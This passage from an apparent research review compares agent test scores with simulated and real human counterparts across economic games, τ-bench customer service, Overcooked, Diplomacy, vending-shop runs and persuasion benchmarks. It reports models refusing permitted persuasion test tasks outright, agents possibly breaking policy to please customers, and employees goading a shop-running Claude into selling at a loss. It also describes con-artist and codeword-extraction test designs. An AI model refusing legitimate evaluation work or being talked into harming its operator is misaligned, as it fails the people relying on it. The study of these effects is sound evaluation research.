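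Suppose an agent contributes one extra token every round and its three counterparts keep responding to one another until their contributions settle. At a response of 0.6, the counterparts together add one token a round, so the extra token costs the agent only 0.2 tokens on balance. At a response of 0.2, they add about 0.23 tokens and the cost rises to 0.51. A simulator that barely responds therefore penalises agents that are skilled at getting others to cooperate.

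The 32-billion-parameter model is an exception, because it answered the hypothetical questions much as people do but showed no human-like decline in actual play. A simulated person can therefore answer questions about strategy as people do without following that strategy from round to round.

Teo also found no defection in the last round. Real players tend to contribute less when they know that the game is about to end. The 32-billion-parameter model kept giving its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, even when told that it was playing the final round. However, it gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. Teo takes this to mean that the models recall a level of cooperation suited to the type of game rather than working out what to do in the current round, but acknowledges that the experiment shows only their behaviour. The results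 also may not apply to larger models. Some of those that Affonso tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro, completely stopped cooperating in a known last round, while others kept cooperating.

Teo's draft also reports a tentative result on punishment. When people can pay to take tokens from one another, contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens. With the Qwen models, contributions fell slightly at every model size. Some of the models mostly punished the players who gave the most, and they showed almost no sign of retaliating against whoever had punished them. An agent that does well with people by punishing free riders would therefore gain nothing from doing so in a test with these models.

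Some models, however, do change their play from round to round. The simulated players in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* moved towards equilibrium over repeated guessing games in much the same way as people, although they started from shallower guesses.

### Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds

The best evidence on how newer models adapt comes from Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used an existing dataset in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play the same programs with nearly the same instructions. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's previous move. Others predicted the player's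 next move and played whatever would beat it.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the rule-following programs, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. People reached similar win rates by the end. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex rule. In an earlier, shorter test of this kind, GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people, so the difference has reversed within a few model generations.

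To explain the win rates, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program to make it predict the data better. They ran it separately on the choices of people and of each model, then compared the simplest programs that predicted well. All of these programs learned which moves had worked well and kept some record of the opponent. The program for people recorded only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models recorded what the opponent tended to play after each move the opponent had made, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed record.

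An agent that plays rock, paper, scissors in a fixed cycle uses each move a third of the time, so an opponent who only counts moves finds nothing to exploit. An opponent who tracks which move follows which wins every round once it has seen the cycle. If the simulated person plays this way, the agent would score lower against it than against a human who needs much longer to notice the cycle. Wang and colleagues stress that the programs are only hypotheses about how the players decide, and the programs describe average people. Still, the program for people predicted the models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were also significantly worse at predicting people than the program for people was.

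We learn less from the study about randomising. Every player's moves were easier to predict than random ones, but that isn't a sign of failure, because playing randomly against an opponent with a pattern gives up wins. The opponent programs that anticipate a player's moves are a better test, because players with habits lose to them more often. Both people and models mostly had lower win rates against these opponents, and the programs that best fit the players' own moves treated the opponent as someone who wasn't studying the player in return. People and models were therefore all level-1 players in this game, even though the models had better records.

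None of the 15 opponents changed rules partway through, so the results show how quickly a model spots a pattern but not how quickly it drops one that no longer holds. Dropping an old pattern quickly would matter in a negotiation where the tested agent opens generously and then hardens its terms.

### Too rational is different from too predictable

A counterpart is too rational if its choices are closer to the best available play than people's are, and too predictable if someone who knows the situation can forecast its next choice more accurately than a person's. It can have one fault without the other. A counterpart that picks rock, paper and scissors at random plays the equilibrium, but its next choice is impossible to forecast. The Qwen model that always guesses 44.44 is trivial to forecast, but its guess is further from equilibrium than the average student's. Llama 4 Maverick had both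 faults in a three-player guessing game with a target of 0.7 times the average, where its guesses averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

When simulated people are too rational, they make too few ordinary human mistakes, so agents that profit from those mistakes score too low and agents that play by the textbook score too high. In the two-thirds game, for example, an agent that guesses 0 misses the winning number by 10.4 against the five models' average and by 24.5 against people.

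Teo (2026) offers a general explanation for this fault in a companion paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. The paper argues that people depart from the textbook solution in structured ways because their computation is limited, and that models whose training text contains the solution reproduce it without those departures. If so, more capable models would not simulate people better in well-known games. The guessing game results only partly support this, since most of the five models stopped well above 0 and none gave the textbook argument for the two-player game.

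Counterparts that are too predictable favour agents that settle on one exact reply and penalise agents whose choices do well against a mixture of people. In the money-request game, for example, a simulated person might always ask for 19, whereas a hypothetical population might be equally likely to ask for 17, 18, 19 or 20.

| The agent asks for | Earnings against the simulated person | Average earnings against the population |
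|---|---|---|
| 18 | 38 | 23 |
| 19 | 19 | 24 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent that asks for 18 earns nearly twice as much as the next-best agent in the test, but slightly less than the best agent when playing with people. The simulated person always makes the same choice and isn't especially rational here.

If a simulated crowd always guesses near 0 in a guessing game, the number of rounds can determine which agents benefit. In a single round, an agent with an accurate picture of people does badly. In a repeated game, any agent that copies the previous winning number does almost perfectly from the second round on. Against people, that agent would guess too high round after round, because human guesses fall gradually as the players learn, and it would lose to an agent that could predict how fast they learn.

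## Customer-service tests run with both real and simulated customers

Most of the comparisons so far put people and models in the same game and looked at what each did. They rarely measured how much an agent's score changes when real people replace simulated ones. Two studies from early 2026 measured this using τ-bench, the customer-service test in which Mei Davis wants to return her water bottle.

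### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The customer can't see the policy document the agent has to follow, and the agent can't see the customer's instruction.

In one airline task, a passenger wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles and will accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible. The policy doesn't let the agent change the passenger's basic economy ticket, but the agent can cancel it within 24 hours of booking. The agent has to look up the reservation, refuse the change, offer to cancel, and act once the passenger agrees. As in the shop tasks, the agent scores 1 only if the final database and any required information in its messages are both correct.

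This design works the same way whether a person or a model types the customer's messages, so a researcher can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the agent, task, tools and scoring rule the same. The difference in success rates directly estimates how much the simulation inflates or deflates the agent's success rate.

But τ-bench is only partly a test of strategic skill, because the customer and the agent usually want the same outcome. Their interests conflict mainly when the customer asks for something the policy forbids, as in the flight example, and the agent has to refuse. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that such conflicts are fairly mild. Its two judge models counted between 0.38 and 0.60 policy violations per task in the airline part of a successor, τ³-bench, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the most adversarial tests it examined. The size of the error in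 customer service may therefore be a poor guide to the error in haggling, where the result depends much more on how easily the other side concedes.

### One agent, 451 people and 31 simulators

In a study from March 2026, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through the crowd-work site Prolific. The participants read a task instruction, played the customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in total. Zhou and colleagues then ran the same agent on the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

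The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the 27 general-purpose simulators. The highest rate was 77.8%, which is 14.2 percentage points above the human figure, but this was the largest of the 27 gaps and not a typical one. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

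Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an overall success rate, both studies also report an outcome calibration error, which Seshadri and colleagues adapted from a measure of whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculate

outcome calibration error = Σ_b w_b · |s_sim(b) − s_hum(b)|

Here s_sim(b) and s_hum(b) are the agent's success rates in group b with simulated and real customers, and w_b is the group's weight. If a simulator overstates success by 20 percentage points on half the tasks and understates it by 20 on the other half, its overall average is correct but its outcome calibration error is 0.20.

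In Zhou and colleagues' study, the error ranged from 0.081 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 0.339 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The median for the 27 general-purpose simulators was 0.123. The gap between the agent's overall success rates with real and simulated customers can't be larger than this error, so for the median simulator it was at most about 12 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their groups of participants with one another and got an error of 0.081, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the agent's results with people about as well as a second group of people did. Much of the error is probably due to chance. If the tasks split evenly into five difficulty groups, each has 33 tasks, and two sets of 33 conversations with the same true success rate typically differ by 8 to 10 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators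 create an "easy mode" for agents, which seems right for many simulators but not all.

The human figure may itself be too high, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as responsible role-play. This filter removes careless customers, who probably make the agent's job harder. In a check against one author's labels, the judge rejected 9 of the 11 conversations labeled bad and 6 of the 40 labeled good.

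### What the simulated customers did differently

The simulated customers were wordier, politer and quicker to suggest an alternative. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

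In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and if possible an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulated customers also tend to give information earlier than people do. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 Mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

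People also complained more directly than GPT-4o did. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, a participant answered "No" and repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right reservation number, asked for help finding it, and told the agent to add three bags to the other booking.

Simulated users show similar habits outside τ-bench. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared 146 people with simulated users when both asked AI assistants for help with trips, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. GPT-4o classified 99.8% of the simulated users' conversations as polite, compared with 4.7% of the people's. Simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and people in 25%. Simulated users wrote about 178 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, and people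 wrote 37. The study supports the claim that simulated users have these habits, although the two groups talked to different mixes of assistants. It had no measure like τ-bench's success rate, so it doesn't support the claim that the habits inflate scores.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence for that second claim is also indirect. They didn't change one habit at a time to see which ones help the agent. Their counts come from word lists and text patterns applied to all of a customer's messages, not just those that follow an agent's mistake. A high rate of changing approach therefore doesn't establish that a simulator forgives errors.

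### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare conversational habits: communication style (D1), how the customer gives information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). Each part is an average over several habits. If M is the simulator's figure for a habit and H is the human one, the score for that habit is

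100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give a score of about 48. The fifth part is the outcome calibration error. The sixth, Eval, is 100 minus the average gap between the model's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the rating scale. The index is the plain average:

User-Sim Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − outcome calibration error) + Eval] / 6

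The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The index weights its components equally, so it is a weak guide for someone who mainly wants an accurate success rate. Raising the outcome calibration error from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the index by only 1.7 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest calibration error of all 31 simulators but ranked 28th on the index, because its style and its reactions to errors were unlike people's.

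The same results cast some doubt on the idea that these habits cause the inflation. If they did, one would expect simulators with more human habits to predict the agent's success better. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an outlier, so leave it aside and split the other 26 general-purpose simulators into the 13 with the highest average on the four conversational parts and the 13 with the lowest. The average calibration error is 0.12 in both halves. Perhaps the word counts miss the habits that matter, or perhaps other differences between the simulators hide the effect. (When Zhou and colleagues prompted one simulator to behave more like their participants, its calibration error grew.)

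By contrast, the agent succeeded less often with the four simulators specialised in imitating people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions rather than to greater realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The low index scores of all four, between 46.9 and 67.2, support that explanation. A simulator could also be both too cooperative and too muddled, and the two faults might cancel out, giving the same success rate as real people even though the simulator doesn't behave like them.

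### Changing only the simulator

*Lost in Simulation*, from January 2026, used an older agent, GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues first ran the agent on all 115 shop tasks with four models as the customer, three times each.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
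| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models is the widest of the six possible gaps and has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the true difference could well be smaller. Seshadri and colleagues also note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in its training data. Still, a change of several points is enough to reorder agents with similar scores if their developers used different simulators.

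For the human study, Seshadri and colleagues ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks by number of successes, from none to five, and chose three from each of the six levels. About 220 people in the United States then each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks. This selection made the simulated success rate exactly 50%. The rate with the US participants was 45.2%, so using simulated customers inflated the overall rate by 4.8 percentage points.

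The outcome calibration error was much larger, at 15.1 points (0.151 on Zhou and colleagues' scale). The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. These two of the six levels of simulated success account for more than half of the total error. The published figures imply that on the other four levels the agent did, on average, about 10 points worse with people than with the simulator.

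### How much of the difficulty pattern could be chance

Five runs are too few to establish how difficult a task is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 15%, it has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of failing all five runs. The level labelled 0% therefore contains tasks that the agent can sometimes complete, and its success on them would probably rise in new runs even with the same simulated customer. Likewise, its success on the tasks labelled 100% would probably fall. This regression to the mean matters because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to supply the simulated scores.

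The results of Yao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks was 61.2% for a single attempt and slightly below 25% for eight out of eight. Suppose that the true success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are then about a = 0.86 and b = 0.54, and a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of

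(a + k) / (a + b + 5)

This is 13% for k = 0 and 60% for k = 3. So regression to the mean would explain about 13 of the 31 points by which people did better on the hardest tasks, but none of the 21-point shortfall on the moderate ones, because 60% is already close to the average for all tasks.

Three tasks per level is also a small sample. Under the same assumptions, the true average for three tasks that each had three successes has a standard error of about 10 points, depending on which tasks the researchers picked. A 21-point shortfall is then only about two standard errors from zero. Regression and chance in the choice of tasks would together give even a perfect simulator an expected calibration error of about 10 points, two-thirds of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues found.

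The paper doesn't discuss regression to the mean. The closest it comes is a second set of simulated runs in which the customer's prompt limited polite phrases. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which Seshadri and colleagues take as evidence that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But by the estimate above, we would expect about 11 to move even if the researchers repeated the runs with the original prompt.

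These calculations are approximate, because the true rates may not follow a beta distribution, and Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer and gave slightly different instructions. Seshadri and colleagues could easily test this directly by running the same 18 tasks again with the original simulator, keeping the old difficulty levels, and comparing the new success rates with the human ones.

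The objection weakens the claim that simulators understate success on hard tasks and overstate it on moderate ones, but it doesn't remove the overall inflation in the agent's success rate. By the same estimate, the agent would succeed about 52% of the time in new simulated runs, around 7 points more than with the American participants. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' results much less, because they set each task's difficulty from its average success rate across all 31 simulators.

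### Differences by dialect and age

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who said they mostly use Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly use African American Vernacular English. They also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people in each age range, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22.

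The table compares the two American groups. Calibration errors are in points.

| Age | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
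| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The overall gap in success rates was 11.2 points and remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from about 8 points among the youngest participants to about 19 among the oldest. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

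Regression to the mean can't explain the gap in success rates between dialects, since both groups drew on the same 18 tasks. But the study doesn't isolate dialect as the cause, because race and dialect varied together and the participants wrote their own messages. The agent chose the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English, which is one clue to the cause.

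The calibration errors for the smaller groups need more caution. The formula adds up absolute gaps, so random noise always increases the error, and small groups have more noise. That is why the error for Standard American English speakers of all ages, 11.7, is lower than the average error for the three age ranges. It is also close to the roughly 10 points that a perfect simulator might get in this design.

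A single simulated customer can't represent both groups. The simulated success rate of 50% is almost exactly right for the Standard American English speakers but about 11 points too high for the others, so the test inflates the agent's score considerably more for a company whose customers resemble the second group.

### Assigned goals and a single agent

The human participants in both studies were also playing a role. They were assigned their goals, and they had no broken air purifier and no money at stake. Role-players may be more patient than real customers, or they may put in less effort because nothing depends on the outcome. They can also misread their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers.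 People might make fewer of these errors when pursuing their own goals.

Assigned goals also remove the customer's decision about whether to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied this decision using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the preceding messages and wrote the customer's next one. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Among the customers who didn't pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

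Even a perfect simulator would produce some of the difference Chen emphasises between 0.09 and 0.40. The simulator has no information about whether the customer will eventually pay, so it can only reproduce the typical next message from customers with that profile and history. Customers about to leave will tend to be less interested than that, and future buyers more interested. But a perfect simulator would not make both figures positive, so the simulated customers were too engaged on average, though the study is a single-author preprint and depends on a model's interpretation of each message. If the finding holds up, τ-bench results will understate the problem for sales and persuasion tests, where customers resist mainly by losing interest.

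Each study also tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators ranked in roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index. But the researchers compared those conversations with the human conversations collected for GPT-5.2. To check how simulated customers rank agents, a developer would have to have people try at least a small set of tasks with each agent.

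### Faults in the scoring

τ-bench sometimes rewards an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the shop tasks. In these tasks the correct result is an unchanged database, often because the agent should refuse the request, and there is no required text to check. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar fault in 5 of the 115 shop tasks. Otherwise its checks were reassuring, because the scoring program gave 0 when the researchers corrupted a database entry or a required answer in a successful run.

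The fault can also lower an agent's score. While building the test, Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and found that four had failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure for finding other such cases in the airline tasks. A reviewer reads the transcript, policy and answer key of a failed run and decides whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

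Participants often disagreed with the program about whether the agent had succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures. Some of those agents may have found an acceptable solution that the designers hadn't anticipated. Others may have pleased the customer by breaking a rule the customer had never seen.

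Both kinds of customer faced the same tasks and the same scoring program, so these faults don't automatically create a gap between them, but they can change its size. On roughly 16% of the 165 tasks, the right result is an unchanged database. A person who becomes confused and gives up on one of these tasks earns the agent a point, whereas a simulated customer who patiently continues gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. A breakdown in the conversation can therefore count as a success, which would make the agent look better with people than it was.

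## Agents that met machine partners and then people

Unrealistic counterparts can distort a score more when two players have to match each other's moves, or compete for territory or money, than they do in customer service. Researchers who trained game-playing agents ran into this problem before language models became common stand-ins for people.

### Cooks trained with copies of themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks the same 20 points, so their interests never conflict.

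Some agents learned by self-play, in which the other cook is a copy of the agent. Others learned in a population of agents that trained together. A third type learned by cooking with an imitation human, a small network trained to predict a person's next move. Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained this network on half of the recordings. They trained a second imitation on the other half and used it only as a test partner.

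The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the imitation human used for testing. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitation human outscored the other two types in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the remaining two.

The self-play agents had learned habits that worked only with a partner who shared them. In a kitchen with two pots, they used one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if all traffic would move in one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

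The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the imitation human used for testing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned an agent's habits during the game and adapted to them, which the imitation couldn't do. If so, testing self-play agents with copies of themselves overestimated how well they play with people, while testing them with the imitation underestimated it.

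Perhaps the imitation human helped only because it behaved more randomly and exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since training in a varied population didn't help much, but they don't rule it out. They also found that relying on a model of people can hurt performance. A planning program that assumed its partner was the first imitation got stuck in loops when it met the second, although both imitations came from the same set of recordings.

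Later work found another weakness in these imitations. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how players divided the cooking and serving in three of the kitchens and found that the imitations didn't cover the full range of human play. The paper concludes that testing with them can't compare training methods comprehensively. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) therefore had 40 people each play with six agents.

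### Why zero-sum games are different

Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go. Self-play is much safer in a two-player zero-sum game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose an agent trains with copies of itself until they reach a Nash equilibrium in which it earns v. In a zero-sum game, the copy's best response keeps the agent's score as low as possible, so the agent earns at least v against people. When both players share one payoff, as in Overcooked, the copy's best response makes the agent's score as high as possible, so the agent earns at most v with people.

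A shared-payoff score can fall even when people make no mistakes. Suppose two players walk towards each other in a corridor and each earns 1 if they pass without colliding.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two players each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Self-play may settle on either, and in both cases the agent earns 1 when tested with copies of itself. But if 90% of people keep right, an agent that learned to keep right earns an average of 0.9 with people, while one that learned to keep left earns 0.1. A two-player zero-sum game can also have several equilibria, but an equilibrium strategy from any of them guarantees the same minimum average payoff against any opponent, so the guarantee doesn't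 depend on which one the agent learned.

Bargaining falls between pure competition and pure cooperation. A counterpart's best response can raise or lower the agent's payoff, so the agent's score with copies of itself is neither a lower nor an upper bound on its score with people.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison because it has a two-player version. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but the support counts only if the two orders match. Researchers used the "no-press" form, in which players can't send messages, so allies can coordinate only through their moves.

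Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In the two-player version, it played 26 games against top human players and took an average of 87% of the available score, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for luck. (It had not reached an exact equilibrium, since a program trained only to exploit it won about 90% of the time.)

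With seven players, the agent no longer has a guaranteed minimum expected score, even though the game is still zero-sum, because a change in one player's strategy can hurt the agent and benefit somebody else. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by having one agent play against six copies of another. DipNet imitates recorded human games, and SearchBot adds a search for better moves to a network trained on human games. The human-initialised agent also started from human games and then improved through self-play, but throughout training it chose among moves that the original human-trained network proposed.

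| Single player | Score with six DipNets | Score with six SearchBots | Score with six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

An agent as good as the other six players scores one-seventh, or 14.3%, as does any agent playing against copies of itself. DORA scores 13 times as much as SearchBot when the other six players are DORAs, but less than half as much as SearchBot when they are human imitators.

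The reversal doesn't depend on having human partners. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again from a different random start, and each version scored only 3% to 8% when playing with six copies of the other, as one would expect if each run had settled on its own conventions. The human-initialised agent, by contrast, kept enough human conventions to do well among SearchBots. A single SearchBot playing with six copies of that agent scored just 0.5%.

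All the seven-player opponents in that study were programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) took the next step and tested agents in 200 games with 62 people. These agents trained by self-play but paid a penalty for straying from human play. In the basic form of this method, the agent chooses move a with probability proportional to

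τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often an imitation of people would choose the move, Q(a) is the agent's estimate of its value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one attack 80% of the time and another 20%, and the agent values the rarer attack at 0.1 more. With λ = 1 it chooses the rarer attack 22% of the time, with λ = 0.1 it does so 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. If people never make a move, τ(a) is zero and the agent never makes it either.

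In the games with people, two agents of this type ranked first and third on a version of the Elo scale. The paper also describes a 2019 agent that self-play made stronger in games with other self-play agents but weaker in games with agents that imitated people.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Tests of language models as shopkeepers offer a more recent but much looser comparison. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine to see whether they could stay coherent over a long period. Individual steps, such as ordering stock or setting a price, were simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over time. The best models still made a profit in most runs.

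A few months later, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system.

| Role | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
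|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | The tested language model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Suppliers | A language model that answers emails | Andon Labs |
| Customers | A formula that turns prices, season and weather into sales | Anthropic employees |
| Restocking | Simulated tools | Andon Labs employees |

The real shop lost money. Claude sold products below cost and gave discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic later recalled that mischievous employees had goaded Claude into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

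The customers in Vending-Bench couldn't haggle, because they were simulated by a formula that only calculated sales from prices. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. If a share d of customers talk the price down to $1.50, the average profit per drink is 1 − 1.5d dollars, which is a loss when d exceeds two-thirds. If no customer asks for a discount, the shop earns $1 per drink even if the shopkeeper would have agreed to one. The simulation left out haggling, the part of the job at which the model later failed, which is a different fault from simulating a person badly.

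The two experiments suggest a gap between simulated and real trade but don't measure it. They used different models, tools, products and suppliers, and Project Vend was a single run with no matching simulation. Its customers were employees of an AI company who knew the shopkeeper was a model and enjoyed testing its limits, so the model might have lost less money with ordinary customers.

Giving a simulated shop better counterparts would solve only part of the problem. Vending-Bench 2 has suppliers that bargain hard, but its score is still the agent's final balance. *AutoVend* (2026), a related test in which agents run several vending sites, points out that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded. For example, an agent that haggles badly could make up the loss by stocking the right drinks.

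### Persuasion tests with simulated targets

The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay* describes MakeMePay, a persuasion test that OpenAI developed. The tested agent plays a con artist, and a second model plays the "mark", who has $100 and can donate some, all or none of it. In a companion test, MakeMeSay, the agent has to get a model that simulates a human to say a secret codeword without the simulated human guessing what it is. The institute quotes a 30% success rate for GPT-4o from OpenAI's own tests, which used 50 codewords with 32 runs each.

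The model playing the mark loses nothing by giving away the $100, since the money is imaginary. A test builder can tell the model to treat the money as valuable, but how much it then resists giving it away depends on the model and the prompt.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran 15 models through adapted versions of MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and seven other automated tests. GPT-4.1 Mini played the target in all seven tests that needed one. For the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.25 across all the models and zero among the five most advanced.

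Much of the disagreement came from the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every MakeMePay conversation. A refusal scores zero, so refusals alone can give a model a low score. In a test that required arguing for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models.

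The choice of model to play the target seemed to matter less. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4.1 Mini as the target in small reruns of two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, about as well as when the researchers repeated runs with the original target. This agreement doesn't show that either target resembles people.

The target's persona had a much larger effect in one test, where agents tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The agents' rankings with two personas had a correlation of −0.30, so agents that did well with one tended to do slightly worse with the other. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the test's reported reliability implies that two random halves of the same conversations would correlate at about 0.7. A builder who tests with only one persona could easily pick the wrong agent.

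Dementaviciute and colleagues also report that, in earlier checks against people, automated tests that rate the quality of an argument agreed well with human judgments. Results were mixed for tests that measure a change in the target's belief or behaviour, as MakeMePay does.

### Persuading people

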